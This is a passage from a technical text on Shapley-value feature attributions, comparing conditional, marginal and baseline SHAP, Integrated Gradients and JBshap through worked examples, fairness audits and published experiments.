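Shapley's theorem shows that only one division of a given game satisfies the axioms, but the axioms provide no reason to prefer one game to another. In the running example, the same prediction led to four games, each with a different pair of attributions as its only division that satisfies the axioms. Lundberg and Lee's theorem has the same limit, even with symmetry restored. They state it for a given way of handling missing features, and their use of conditional expectations is a separate choice.

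Someone with good reasons for choosing a particular game v still has to divide its payoff, and the theorem then leaves only one way to do so. Those reasons have to come from outside the theorem, but Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they argue that the variety of possible games makes the uniqueness result meaningless for explaining models.

Restating the four axioms as requirements on the model still leaves a choice of method. Sundararajan and Najmi note that infinitely many methods satisfy all four when features are continuous. One is Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from the reference to the input and adds up each feature's effect along the way. For the model (x1 + x2)³, with input (5, 1) and reference (0, 0), it gives 180 and 36, while the Shapley values of the baseline game are 170 and 46. Both pairs add up to 216. Sundararajan and Najmi need further axioms to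 single out the baseline version, about how attributions respond to a feature's units and to increases in its value.

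## The dummy property, and why a feature the model ignores can get credit

The dummy property requires that any feature the model doesn't use get zero attribution. The null-player axiom is similar, but its condition is about the game rather than the model.

| Requirement | Feature i must get zero if | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Null-player axiom | v(S ∪ i) = v(S) for every S without i | the game |
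| Dummy property | f(x) = f(x′) for all inputs x and x′ that differ only in feature i | the model |

The second condition must hold for every possible input, so a feature that a decision tree checks for some applicants but never reaches for others does not count as unused. Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021) propose a separate property for that case in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*.

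A feature the model ignores is always a null player in the baseline game. It may not be one in the conditional game, because it can give information about a feature the model uses, so adding it to a coalition can change the model's expected output.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that giving credit to a feature the model ignores is compatible with Shapley's original axioms and violates only the dummy axiom that Sundararajan and Najmi state for the model.

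### A used feature and an unused one

Take the model f(x1, x2) = 10·x1, which ignores x2. Each feature is 1 in half of all cases and 0 in the other half, and the two are equal with probability q. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 10 and the average prediction is 5, so there are 5 points to share. The conditional game is

- v(∅) = 5
- v(1) = 10
- v(2) = 10q, because x1 = 1 in a fraction q of the cases with x2 = 1
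- v(12) = 10

Feature 1 adds 5 if it arrives first and 10 − 10q if it arrives second. Feature 2 adds 10q − 5 if it arrives first and nothing if it arrives second, because x1 has already settled the output. The averages are

φ1 = ½·5 + ½·(10 − 10q) = 7.5 − 5q

φ2 = ½·(10q − 5) + ½·0 = 5q − 2.5

| q | v(2) | Feature 1 (used) | Feature 2 (unused) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 6.5 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
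| 0.8 | 8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

At q = 0.5, the features are independent and feature 2, which the model doesn't use, gets no credit. As q rises above 0.5, x2 = 1 becomes stronger evidence that x1 = 1, and feature 2 gets more of the credit. Below 0.5, x2 = 1 is evidence that x1 = 0, so feature 2 gets a negative attribution.

At q = 1 the features are substitutes in this game, so substitutability requires an equal split. A rule that gave feature 2 zero would also have to give feature 1 zero, and the total would be 0 instead of 5. So no rule can satisfy efficiency, substitutability and the dummy property together in this game.

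We can also use the row for q = 0.8 to explain the values reported for the linear part in the section on additivity. In the running example, where the features agree in 80% of cases, the term 10·x1 gives 3.5 to x1 and 1.5 to x2, and the term 4·x2 gives 0.6 to x1 and 1.4 to x2. The totals are the reported 4.1 for x1 and 2.9 for x2.

Feature 2 can get at most half the total credit here, but several unused features together can get more. Suppose the data contain nine exact copies of feature 1 and the model uses none of the copies. Every coalition except the empty one then has the value 10, so all ten features are substitutes and each gets 0.5, a tenth of the total, even though feature 1 is the only one in the formula.

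### A weak correlation and a large attribution

Sundararajan and Najmi show the failure with the model y² from the section on additivity. For the input (5, 5), the unused feature x gets 11.25 of the 22.5 points. That input has a tiny probability ε, and x is 1 in all other cases, so knowing that x = 5 identifies the input as surely as knowing that y = 5.

With ε = 0.0001, the correlation between the features in this example is only 0.07. For the two common inputs, knowing that x = 1 gives almost no information about y, and x gets an attribution of about −0.001. For the rare input, x gets half of the total attribution. An unused feature can therefore get a large attribution for an individual prediction even when its correlation with the used features is low.

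### Failure in principle and failure of estimation

Sundararajan and Najmi also tested for the problem on real data from the 442 diabetes patients mentioned earlier. They used Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The resulting model used three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one of six blood measurements. Across 20 explained predictions, conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the seven unused features, which included age and sex, whereas the baseline version gave them zero.

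Two problems contribute to this result. Unused features can carry real information about used ones, and the study also has the estimation problem described in the section on substitutability. It averaged over exact matches, so a tiny amount of noise in the data is enough to make all ten attributions identical.

Exact matching gives credit to a feature the model ignores even when the features are independent. Suppose the model is 10·x1 and both features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For x1 = 0.9, the prediction is 9 and the average is 5, so the correct conditional attributions are 4 for x1 and 0 for x2. Exact matching gives 2 to each. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because continuous values hardly ever repeat. A better estimator reduces the problem, but every estimator has some error. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*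 (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown, so software has to approximate it.

The example with q specifies the whole distribution, so nothing has to be estimated, and the unused feature still gets 2 at q = 0.9. Better software could not remove this credit, because it is the correct Shapley value of the conditional game. The diabetes study can't show how much of the credit for the seven unused features was of this kind.

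Chen, Janizek and colleagues provide cleaner evidence from an American health survey. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They assumed that the features followed a multivariate normal distribution, which let them calculate conditional averages with an exact formula instead of searching for matching people. Body mass index got zero credit with the marginal value function. With the conditional one, it received some credit, and the four features in the model looked less important than when body mass index was left out of the calculation. Sparse matches can't explain this result, although it depends on the assumption of normality.

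### When unused features do get zero

Sundararajan and Najmi show that conditional SHAP has the dummy property if all the features are independent. In that case, the conditional game is the same as the marginal one, in which features the model doesn't use get zero credit.

The property holds if the unused features, taken together, carry no information about the used ones. The unused features may be correlated with each other, so full independence isn't required. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) claims that the Shapley value, as a measure of global importance, gives a feature zero only if it is independent of the outcome and of all other features. This condition is too strict, because a feature related only to other irrelevant features never improves a prediction, which makes it a null player with a value of zero.

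The words "taken together" matter, because checking features in pairs can miss the problem. Let the model be 10·x1 again, let x1 and x2 be independent coin flips, and let x3 equal 1 exactly when x1 and x2 differ. Any two of these features are independent, so neither x2 nor x3 alone gives any information about x1, but together they determine it. For the input (1, 1, 0), feature 2 adds 5 points when it joins feature 3, and nothing otherwise. That coalition has a weight of 1/6, so feature 2 gets a SHAP value of 0.83. Feature 3 gets the same, and feature 1 gets 3.33.

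*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) tests a related case for global importance. The paper simulates two chains of three features, in which each feature equals the previous one plus noise and the outcome depends only on the last feature of each chain. SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to prediction error, gave clear importance to the earlier features and did worse on these data than any other method tested. The earlier features are useless once the last one is known, but they improve the prediction in coalitions that lack it.

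### The functional null axiom

In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) give a general account of which methods have the dummy property. They call this property the functional null axiom, to distinguish it from the null-player axiom of game theory. Their version covers attributions to groups of features as well as to individual features.

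The account starts by writing the model as a sum of terms, one for each group of features T, where the term g_T depends only on the features in T:

f(x) = sum of g_T(x) over all groups T, including the empty one

A model can be split into terms like this in many ways, and each method of handling absent features produces one such split. The term for the empty group is the base value. For a fixed input, the other terms are the coefficients c(T) from the proof of Shapley's theorem, so a feature's attribution is again the sum of g_T/|T| over the groups T that contain it. For the model 10·x1 and the input (1, 1), the terms are as follows.

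| Group | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5 | 5 |
| Feature 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Feature 2 | 10q − 5 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 5 − 10q | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 10 |

The conditional column contains a separate effect of feature 2 and an interaction between the features, although the formula 10·x1 has neither. These two terms cancel in the total, but feature 2 gets all of its own effect and only half of the interaction, so its attribution is 5q − 2.5.

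Gevaert and Saeys call a decomposition independence-preserving if every term that involves an unused feature is zero. They prove that this happens exactly when removing an unused feature along with any group T gives the same result as removing T alone. If a method's decomposition is independence-preserving and its rule for dividing credit satisfies the null-player axiom, the method satisfies the functional null axiom.

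The baseline and marginal value functions satisfy the dummy property because changing the value of a feature that f ignores doesn't change f's output. The conditional value function violates it because removing x2 also removes evidence about x1, which changes the best guess about x1.

Their own counterexample is the model f = x1 with two normally distributed features that have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance σ. For the input (0, 1), the prediction equals the average, so the attributions must sum to zero. Knowing only that x2 = 1 moves the best guess of the prediction from 0 to σ. Feature 2 therefore gets σ/2 and feature 1 gets −σ/2. The paper gives −σ/2 for feature 2 because its calculation uses the formula for feature 1. This error doesn't affect the argument, which requires only that feature 2 get a nonzero value.

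Gevaert and Saeys present the axiom as a description of how a method behaves, not as a test that every good method must pass. Researchers disagree about whether a feature should get credit for indirect influence through its correlation with other features.

### Auditing a model for a protected attribute

The distinction has practical consequences when someone uses SHAP to check whether a model relies on gender or race. Suppose a lender's model gives a risk score of 10 to anyone who works part-time and 0 to everyone else. Half of the applicants are women, and 90% of the women but only 10% of the men work part-time. This is the earlier example with q = 0.9, where x1 stands for part-time work and x2 for being a woman. If gender is one of the players, the conditional attributions are

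| Applicant | Score | Part-time or full-time work | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, part-time | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Man, part-time | 10 | 7 | −2 |
| Woman, full-time | 0 | −7 | 2 |
| Man, full-time | 0 | −3 | −2 |

The model treats a man and a woman with the same working hours identically, but an auditor could easily conclude from the explanation that it adds to women's scores and subtracts from men's. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an explanation may make a model look sensitive to a feature even when the model complies with a rule against using it. The unused feature also distorts the credit for the used one. Part-time work gets 3 points for the woman and 7 for the man, although its effect on their scores is the same.

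The attribution to gender reflects a real difference in scores, which average 9 for women and 1 for men. Chen, Janizek and colleagues see this as an advantage, because conditional SHAP values can reveal that a model depends on a sensitive feature through its correlates, even after the developers have removed the feature itself. They add that simpler tools, such as correlation analysis, can also find such proxies.

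Which of these findings matters depends on the standard of fairness. Raskutti and colleagues describe several common standards as different definitions of what it means for a protected attribute to be irrelevant. Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute, and the lender's model fails this badly. Equalized odds requires independence among people with the same true outcome, so passing depends on who actually defaults. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute not change the prediction, so passing depends on whether gender affects working hours. The lender's model passes only the narrowest requirement, that the formula never respond to gender.

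Conditional attributions are not a reliable measure of demographic parity either. With two features, the attribution to an unused one is half the difference between its group's average prediction and the overall average, here ½·(9 − 5) = 2. With more features, this relationship no longer holds. In the example with nine copies, each copy's group average differs from the overall average by 5 points, but each copy gets only 0.5. In the coin-flip example, the average prediction is the same for both values of x2, but feature 2 still gets 0.83.

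An auditor can answer both questions more directly. To find out whether the model uses gender, the auditor can change gender in the input, keep everything else fixed and check whether the output changes. If it changes even once, the model uses gender. To find out whether the scores differ between groups, the auditor can compare the group averages. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the marginal value function credits only features that the model uses, so it would give gender zero here. But that zero would not measure the gap between 9 and 1, and the marginal version has disputed side effects.

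### A zero does not prove that a feature is unused

An auditor also can't treat a zero attribution as proof that the model ignores a feature. The null-player axiom and the dummy property let us infer a feature's attribution from its marginal contributions, but not the reverse. Positive and negative marginal contributions can cancel to zero, as they did for feature 1 in the model 2·x1 + 5·x2 − 4·x1·x2.

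Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, show how cancellation can hide discrimination. Their invented admissions model uses only gender and department:

f(g, d) = g + d − 2·d·g

Here g is 1 for women and −1 for men, d is 1 for one department and −1 for the other, and the college admits anyone with a score above 0. Suppose gender and department are independent and each value is equally common. The average score is then 0, and the marginal and conditional value functions give the same attributions.

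| Applicant | Department | Score | Admitted | Gender | Department's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| Man | 1 | 2 | yes | 0 | 2 |
| Woman | −1 | 2 | yes | 2 | 0 |
| Man | −1 | −4 | no | −2 | −2 |

The woman who applies to department 1 is rejected while a man with the same application is admitted, yet gender gets an attribution of zero for both of them. For the woman, gender raises the expected score by 1 if it is added first and lowers it by 1 if it is added second.

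Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues propose a supplementary number, the Shapley residual, that measures how much a feature's marginal contribution varies from one coalition to another. The residual is zero only if the feature contributes the same amount to every coalition. A feature with a zero attribution and a zero residual therefore contributes zero to every coalition, so it is a null player. In the admissions example the residuals are not zero, so a reader can tell that the attributions leave something out. Residuals also distinguish x1 + x2 + x3 from x1 + 2·x2·x3. With independent features of mean 0, the Shapley values for the input (1, 1, 1) are 1, 1 and 1 in both models, but only the second model has nonzero residuals, for features 2 and 3.

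Raskutti and colleagues make the same point about the null-player axiom and extend it to causal Shapley values. They describe cancellation only as a possibility, and know of no evidence that it happens often in practice or of any general condition that rules it out.

They also tested MinShap, a method that replaces the average of a feature's marginal contributions to predictive performance with the smallest one. On the simulated chains, it correctly gave the earlier features no credit. But when the outcome depended only on interactions, it gave every feature zero, including the ones that produced the outcome. A feature that is useless without its partner contributes nothing when it is added first, so its smallest contribution is zero.

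Looking at many predictions is a better safeguard. In the admissions table, gender gets zero in two rows and 2 or −2 in the others, so its average absolute attribution is 1. If the features are independent, a feature that affects the output at inputs that occur must get a nonzero attribution for at least one of them. This is because the terms g_T are then uncorrelated, so the variance of a feature's attribution across inputs is the sum of the variances of its terms, each divided by |T|². That sum is zero only if every term that involves the feature is zero.

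Even this safeguard can fail when features are dependent. Take the model 10·x1 + 7·(x2 − x3), where x3 always equals x2 and both are independent of x1. The last two terms cancel in every real case. With the conditional value function, features 2 and 3 are therefore null players and get zero for every prediction, although changing either of them alone would change the output. The marginal value function gives them credit, but only because it combines values of x2 and x3 that never occur together.

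## What it costs to give unused features zero

The marginal value function has the dummy property, and the proof takes one line. If f never responds to feature i, then for every random case X and every coalition S without i,

f(x_S, x_i, X_R) = f(x_S, X_i, X_R)

where R stands for the remaining features. The two inputs differ only in feature i, so the outputs are equal. Averaging both sides over X gives v(S ∪ i) = v(S), which makes feature i a null player with an attribution of zero. For the baseline value function, the same equation holds with the reference r in place of X.

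The proof requires v(S) and v(S ∪ i) to be averages over the same cases. The conditional value function doesn't meet this requirement, because v(S ∪ i) averages only over cases that also match the input on feature i.

### Inputs that never occur

The marginal version joins values from two cases, so it can produce impossible combinations. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, where x1 and x2 are normally distributed and x3 is their product. In a case with x1 = 2 and x2 = 3, x3 must be 6. To compute v(12), the marginal version keeps the 2 and the 3 but takes x3 from another case, so it may need the model's output at (2, 3, −0.5). The training data contain no such case, so they don't determine what a flexible model returns there.

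Whatever the model returns still enters the attributions. Suppose that x1 and x2 are always equal, and that both are 0 in half of all cases and 1 in the other half. A model predicts 0 for (0, 0) and 10 for (1, 1), and we want to explain the prediction for (1, 1). The average prediction is 5, so there are 5 points to share. With the marginal value function, v(1) = 5 + f(1, 0)/2 and v(2) = 5 + f(0, 1)/2, which gives

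φ1 = 2.5 + [f(1, 0) − f(0, 1)]/4

φ2 = 2.5 − [f(1, 0) − f(0, 1)]/4

The split therefore depends entirely on two outputs at inputs that never occur.

| Model | f(1, 0) | f(0, 1) | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10·x1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 10·x2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 5·x1 + 5·x2 | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| One that extrapolates wildly | 100 | 0 | 27.5 | −22.5 |

All four models make the same prediction for every case in the data. The first two rows illustrate the dummy property, and the last shows a possible consequence of it.

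### Two copies and three requirements

No other method could keep the zeros in the first two rows while using only realistic inputs. Let f = 10·x1 and g = 10·x2, with the same data as above, and suppose a method's attributions depend only on the data distribution and on predictions for inputs that occur. Since f and g make the same predictions for all of those inputs, the method must give them the same attributions. The dummy property requires zero for x2 in f, which doesn't use x2, and zero for x1 in g, which doesn't use x1. Both features therefore get zero in both models, but efficiency requires the attributions to total 5.

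A method therefore has to give up efficiency, the dummy property or its reliance on realistic inputs. The argument doesn't use substitutability, additivity or the Shapley formula, so no other rule for dividing the credit would avoid the conflict.

Relaxing efficiency a little doesn't remove the contradiction, which arises for any method that gives some credit to at least one feature when a prediction differs from the average. A method can keep the other two requirements only by leaving the whole difference unexplained, as the basic form of LOCO does when it gives every copy zero credit.

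The conditional version gives up the dummy property and assigns 2.5 to each feature in both models. This is defensible if x1 and x2 will always be equal, because f and g then give the same output on every realistic input, and nobody can change x2 alone to see that f ignores it. But if x1 and x2 are readings from two thermometers that always agreed in the training data, f and g give different outputs as soon as one thermometer breaks. An engineer who wants to know which thermometer the model depends on needs the outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though those inputs were unrealistic during training.

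Exact copies are uncommon, and if x1 and x2 differ even in one case in a million, the contradiction disappears, because f and g then make different predictions for a case that occurs, and a method that uses only such cases can tell them apart. But if the features agree with probability 1 − δ, f and g still make the same prediction in all but a fraction δ of cases. Any method with efficiency and the dummy property must nevertheless give feature 1 all 5 points in f and none in g, however small δ is. The conditional attributions of feature 1 are 2.5 + 5δ in f and 2.5 − 5δ in g, or 2.55 and 2.45 when δ = 0.01. For near-copies, one therefore has to choose between zero credit for unused features and attributions that change little when few predictions change.

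### Setting an input as an intervention

The choice between the conditional and marginal versions has divided researchers since 2019, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* still called it controversial in 2026. Janzing and colleagues make the main argument for the marginal version. They distinguish a real-world feature from the number someone enters for it in the program. An applicant's age may influence her income, but entering a different age doesn't change the number in the income field. The inputs cause the output, and real-world relations among the features don't affect how the program works.

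To measure what an input does, one should therefore set it and leave the others alone. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(X_S = x_S) means that someone sets the features in S instead of observing them, this gives

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

The right-hand side is the marginal value function. Observing x_S would also change our expectations about the other features, so the conditional version credits the features in S with effects that belong to others. Janzing and colleagues conclude that Lundberg and Lee's definition was wrong and their approximation was right, and that researchers therefore make SHAP worse when they replace the approximation with a better estimate of the conditional expectation.

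Their experiments are weaker evidence for this than they seem. They used linear models, took the true attribution of feature i to be its coefficient times (xi − E[xi]), and measured how far each version departed from it. In one test, they repeatedly picked four of the 561 features in a data set of smartphone motion recordings and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. The marginal version came closer in all the tests. But for a linear model, this "true" attribution is the marginal attribution, so the tests could not have favored the conditional version. They do show how much the two versions differ when features are correlated.

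The causal argument is sound as an account of the program. It answers a definite question and requires no knowledge of causes outside the computer. But it doesn't show that the answer is useful when the output depends on extrapolating far beyond the data, as in the last row of the table.

### The case for realistic inputs

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) argues for the conditional version. A data manifold is the set of inputs consistent with the relations among the features, such as the line x1 = x2 in the example of the copies. Many formulas can match a model on the manifold but differ from it elsewhere. The conditional version gives them all the same explanation, while the marginal version can give each a different one.

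They see this as a danger for audits. If the other features determine gender, a developer can replace gender in the formula with an expression in those features. The new model makes the same predictions for all real people, but its marginal attribution for gender is zero. In a similar test, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original in 98.5% of cases. Its marginal attribution for sex was zero when averaged over people, but the conditional attributions were similar for both networks.

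As with the lender's model in the previous section, the zero is correct because changing the input for sex does not change the formula's output, but it is not evidence that the predictions have become less unequal.

Their experiment on outlier detection is harder to rebut, because the correct explanation is known. They generated 10,000 cases with 20 features. In 99% of the cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A standard outlier detector, an isolation forest, classified all cases correctly. A good explanation of an outlier should give the five deviating features the largest attributions. The marginal version failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, while the conditional version made far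 fewer errors.

This happens because combining values from different cases produces new outliers. Even when a coalition contained only normal features, the marginal version often filled in the rest with readings of the opposite hidden value, and the detector reacted to the mismatch. The marginal version works especially badly for an outlier detector, which is designed to respond to unusual combinations. Other flexible models can also behave erratically on inputs unlike their training data, but a smooth or linear model may extrapolate without trouble.

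Frye and colleagues also show that as a model's predicted probability of an outcome y approaches the true one, the conditional v(S) approaches the probability of y given the features in S. They checked this with survey data on drug use, training a random forest to predict LSD use from ten yes-or-no features. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions and divided the models' accuracy among the features. The result agreed with the conditional explanation of the single forest. Conditional attributions therefore show which features carry information about the outcome, and for that purpose it matters little which of several informative features the forest used.

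Frye and colleagues propose two methods for estimating the conditional averages. One trains a second network to predict the first network's output from partial inputs. Yeh and colleagues prove that if the second network fits its training data perfectly, it returns the average over exact matches. With continuous features, this gives every feature the same attribution, so in practice the method relies on the second network fitting imperfectly.

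### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen and colleagues argue that no single value function is correct for every purpose. They recommend the marginal one for explaining a particular model and the conditional one for learning about the process that produced the data. For example, take the linear model x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 and the input (1, 1, 1), where all features have mean 0 and variance 1. The marginal attributions are 1, 2 and 3. If features 2 and 3 are jointly normal with correlation ρ, and feature 1 is independent of both, the conditional attributions are 1, 2 + ρ/2 and 3 − ρ/2, so a positive correlation brings the attributions of features 2 and 3 closer together.

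For the first purpose, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, set up to ten of them to their average values in that order, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This had to happen because the log-odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so setting a feature to its average removes exactly its marginal attribution. The test confirms that marginal attributions measure single changes to the input of a linear model, but not that an applicant could make those changes one at a time.

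Kumar and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about such advice. Suppose a model has one feature x, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the score is 2 − (x − 1)². A person with x = 1 gets a score of 2, and the average score is 0, so x has an attribution of 2. The person already has the maximum score, but the positive attribution may lead them to conclude that raising x further would help. The marginal and conditional versions are identical when there is only one feature, so switching between them can't fix this problem.

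In their second experiment, Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukemia and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model to predict the response. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, so it may drop a gene that affects the response and keep one that is only correlated with it. The dummy property then requires an attribution of zero for the dropped gene. When genes were ranked by average absolute attribution, conditional SHAP values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal ones at every point in the list, so a researcher choosing genes for laboratory tests is better off without the dummy property here.

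If the aim is to learn about the data, changing the model can work as well as changing the explanation. Elastic Net, like Lasso, is a form of linear regression, but it spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Marginal attributions for an Elastic Net model did about as well as conditional ones for Lasso. Tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while computing the conditional attributions took six hours on a laptop with 1,000 samples.

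Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". The conditional version requires a model of how the features relate to one another, which can be harder to build than the model it explains. It also requires deciding which features count as players. The marginal version avoids both problems but depends on how the model extrapolates, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Kumar and colleagues cite Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but not on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates.

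From this they conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general measure of feature importance. They also cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still relied on it to judge whether a model was ready for use. The two-copies argument shows that the technical part of their complaint also applies to methods that do not use Shapley values, so abandoning the Shapley value would not by itself remove the conflict. Chen and colleagues seem right that the purpose should determine the choice, although their slogan makes the marginal approach sound safer than it is. The attributions of 27.5 and −22.5 in the table above are true to the model but useless to someone who wants to understand its predictions for real cases.

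### The uniqueness theorem for the baseline version

Sundararajan and Najmi side with the dummy property and look for a method that the axioms single out when they apply to the model. Since the four basic axioms are not enough for this, they add two requirements:

- Affine scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of a feature, for instance from Celsius to Fahrenheit, must not change any attribution, provided the model and the reference change accordingly.
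- Demand monotonicity: if f never decreases as feature i increases, then raising the value of feature i in the input must not lower its attribution.

In the earlier example, recoding gender changed a man's attribution. This does not violate affine scale invariance, because the reference stayed at zero instead of being recoded along with the feature.

Under minor technical conditions, the Shapley value of the baseline game is the only method that satisfies all six requirements for a given reference input. The proof turns the problem into one that economists had already solved, about sharing the cost of a service among people with different demands. In a cost-sharing problem, the reference is zero, demands are never negative, and cost never falls as demand grows. Affine scale invariance lets one shift and flip the features so that the reference is zero and the input is nonnegative. If the model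 still decreases somewhere, one adds a linear function steep enough to make the sum increase everywhere. By linearity, the attributions for the model are those for the sum minus those for the linear function, and both are cost-sharing problems. A 1999 theorem by the economists Friedman and Moulin then implies that only one method satisfies the requirements.

Conditional attributions can violate demand monotonicity badly. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is 100·x + y, and the cases (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Raising y from 0 to 1 while x = 1 raises the prediction from 100 to 101. But y's attribution falls from 16.1 to −7.9, because x is certain to be 1 when y = 0 but not when y = 1.

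The theorem assumes a given reference, so it doesn't help in choosing one. It also doesn't make the inputs realistic. For example, if the reference for an image is a black picture, the baseline version evaluates the model on images with scattered pixels blacked out.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which also satisfies the four basic axioms at the level of the model, gives feature i the attribution

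(xi − ri) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (r + α·(x − r)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xi measures how fast the output changes with feature i at a point on the straight line from r to x. If f does not depend on the feature, this derivative is zero everywhere and so is the attribution, which proves the dummy property. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(r) because together they accumulate the whole change in f along the line. Linearity holds because derivatives and integrals are linear. Two features with symmetric roles and equal values have equal derivatives at every point on the line, so their attributions are equal.

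We can now derive the two pairs of attributions reported earlier for (x1 + x2)³, with reference (0, 0) and input (5, 1). The baseline game has v(1) = 5³ = 125, v(2) = 1³ = 1 and v(12) = 6³ = 216, so

φ1 = ½·125 + ½·(216 − 1) = 170

φ2 = ½·1 + ½·(216 − 125) = 46

For Integrated Gradients, both partial derivatives are 3·(x1 + x2)². At the point (5α, α), each equals 108·α², whose integral from 0 to 1 is 36. The attributions are therefore 5·36 = 180 for x1 and 1·36 = 36 for x2.

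The baseline version averages over two routes along the edges of a rectangle, each changing one feature completely before the other. Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. If we divided each feature's change into many small steps, treated every step as a separate player and computed Shapley values, the features' totals would approach 180 and 36 for a smooth model. Janzing and colleagues cite a theorem that explains why so many methods satisfy the basic axioms. If a method satisfies efficiency, linearity and the dummy property, and its attributions depend only on the function the model computes, then it is a weighted average of methods that each follow some path from the reference to the input.

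Sundararajan and Najmi prove that if proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies the axioms. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when f depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. Here the required ratio is 5 to 1, but 170 to 46 is about 3.7 to 1. They find the proportional result slightly more principled and point out that the straight line from a black image to a photograph passes only through dimmer versions of the photograph. But Integrated Gradients needs derivatives, so it can't explain tree ensembles.

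The two-copies argument also applies to Integrated Gradients, even though the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) never leaves x1 = x2. The method still gives all the credit to x1 in the model 10·x1 and to x2 in the model 10·x2. It distinguishes these models by their partial derivatives, which compare each point on the line with neighbors where only one copy has changed. The method therefore depends on unrealistic inputs, although they are very close to the line.

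### Weighting outputs by how likely the input is

Yeh and colleagues try to combine the advantages of both sides. Their Joint Baseline Shapley, or JBshap, starts from the baseline version and multiplies each output by the probability of the input, or by its density if the features are continuous:

v(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄) · p(x_S, r_S̄)

An input that never occurs has p = 0, so the model's output there has no effect. For the two copies with the reference (0, 0), each single-feature coalition has value 0 and the coalition of both has value 10·½ = 5. Each copy therefore gets 2.5, whether the model is 10·x1 or 10·x2.

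By the two-copies argument, such a method has to give something up. JBshap weakens the dummy property, so that only a feature that affects neither the model nor the density is guaranteed zero. It also changes efficiency, so that the attributions sum to f(x)·p(x) − f(r)·p(r), which is 5 in this example, although the prediction exceeds the reference prediction by 10.

The weaker dummy property fails to guarantee zero for more unused features than one might expect. Suppose the model is 10·x1 and the features are independent, with x1 equal to 1 in half of all cases and x2 equal to 1 in 80%. For the input (1, 1) and reference (0, 0), JBshap gives feature 1 an attribution of 2.5 and feature 2 an attribution of 1.5, the latter only because feature 2's value is common. The conditional version would give feature 2 zero, since feature 2 carries no information about feature 1. JBshap gives feature 2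 an attribution of 3 even when the model returns 10 for every input.

In return, JBshap resists manipulation. Yeh and colleagues require that when the density-weighted difference between two models is small, the difference between their games is small too. The baseline and conditional versions both fail this requirement. If only 0.1% of cases share the known values, changing the predictions for those cases by 10 makes a weighted difference of at most 0.01, but it can change the conditional v(S) by 10. Yeh and colleagues prove that JBshap's product of f and p is the only value function that combines this robustness with their versions of linearity, symmetry and the dummy property, and a few conditions on which inputs v(S) may depend on.

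They tested this on census data with a network they had deliberately biased by sex. They fine-tuned it to respond to sex in the opposite direction on unrealistic inputs, while more than 99% of its test predictions stayed the same. The average attribution to sex turned negative with the baseline and marginal versions, fell by more than half with two estimates of the conditional version, and fell only slightly with JBshap. This weakens the claim that the conditional version is safe from manipulation, at least in the forms that people can compute.

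Yeh and colleagues tested JBshap on photographs by removing the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring how quickly a score fell. They used the area under the curve, where lower is better. When the score was f multiplied by p, JBshap did best, with 0.207 against 0.270 for the baseline version and 0.348 for the conditional one. When the score was the model's output alone, the baseline version did best, with 0.504 against 0.549 and 0.556 for the other two. JBshap is the Shapley value of a different quantity, so it doesn't divide the prediction itself among the features.

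### Unused features in causal value functions

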